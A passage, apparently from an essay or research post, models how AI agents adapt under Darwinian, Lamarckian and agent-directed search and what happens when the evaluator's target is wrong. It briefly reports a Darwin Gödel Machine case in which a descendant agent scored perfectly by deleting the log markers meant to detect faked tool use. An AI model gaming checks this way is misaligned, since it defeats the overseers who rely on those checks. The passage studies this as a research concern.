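| Agent-directed, one variant | A variant first closes between 0 and 50% of the gap, and learning follows | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, starting from the best of ten variants | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the right behaviour starts out rare, while the other mechanisms don't need anyone to have it at the start. Testing more variants brings diminishing returns, because even the best variant can close only half the gap.

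If learning closed less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population would adapt more slowly in the long run than the Darwinian one, because learning also shrinks the differences that selection acts on.

The model assumes much of what we would want it to explain. An evaluator always recognises the best variant, and every variant moves toward the new optimum, so the agent always searches in the right direction. Blind selection is slow largely because its variants have no such direction. The results therefore illustrate how much it helps to search in the right direction, but not how an agent could come to do so. The Darwinian version also has no mutation, which would matter if nobody had the right behaviour at the start.

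### Faster search toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target value. The agents improve just as quickly by the evaluator's standard, but they settle on the wrong behaviour, and testing more variants only gets them there sooner.

Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The experimenters wanted to stop agents from pretending to have used a tool, and detected this through markers in the agents' logs. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

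Natural selection can correct the error in the model because it acts on actual offspring rather than the evaluator's assessment. The rare lineage with the right behaviour eventually outgrows the misdirected one. But the correction is weaker when the wrong target is closer to the right one. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 instead of 0.60, the right lineage's advantage is only about 0.005 per generation, and a lineage that starts with one member in 10,000 needs roughly 1,800 generations to become half of the population.

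This is another example of Branwen's backstop, a slow process that selects by real results and limits the harm a fast learner can do with a mistaken goal. It works only if a lineage with the right behaviour still exists. If a company copies one misdirected agent everywhere, there is no such lineage, so people have to correct the agent by checking what it does against what they wanted.
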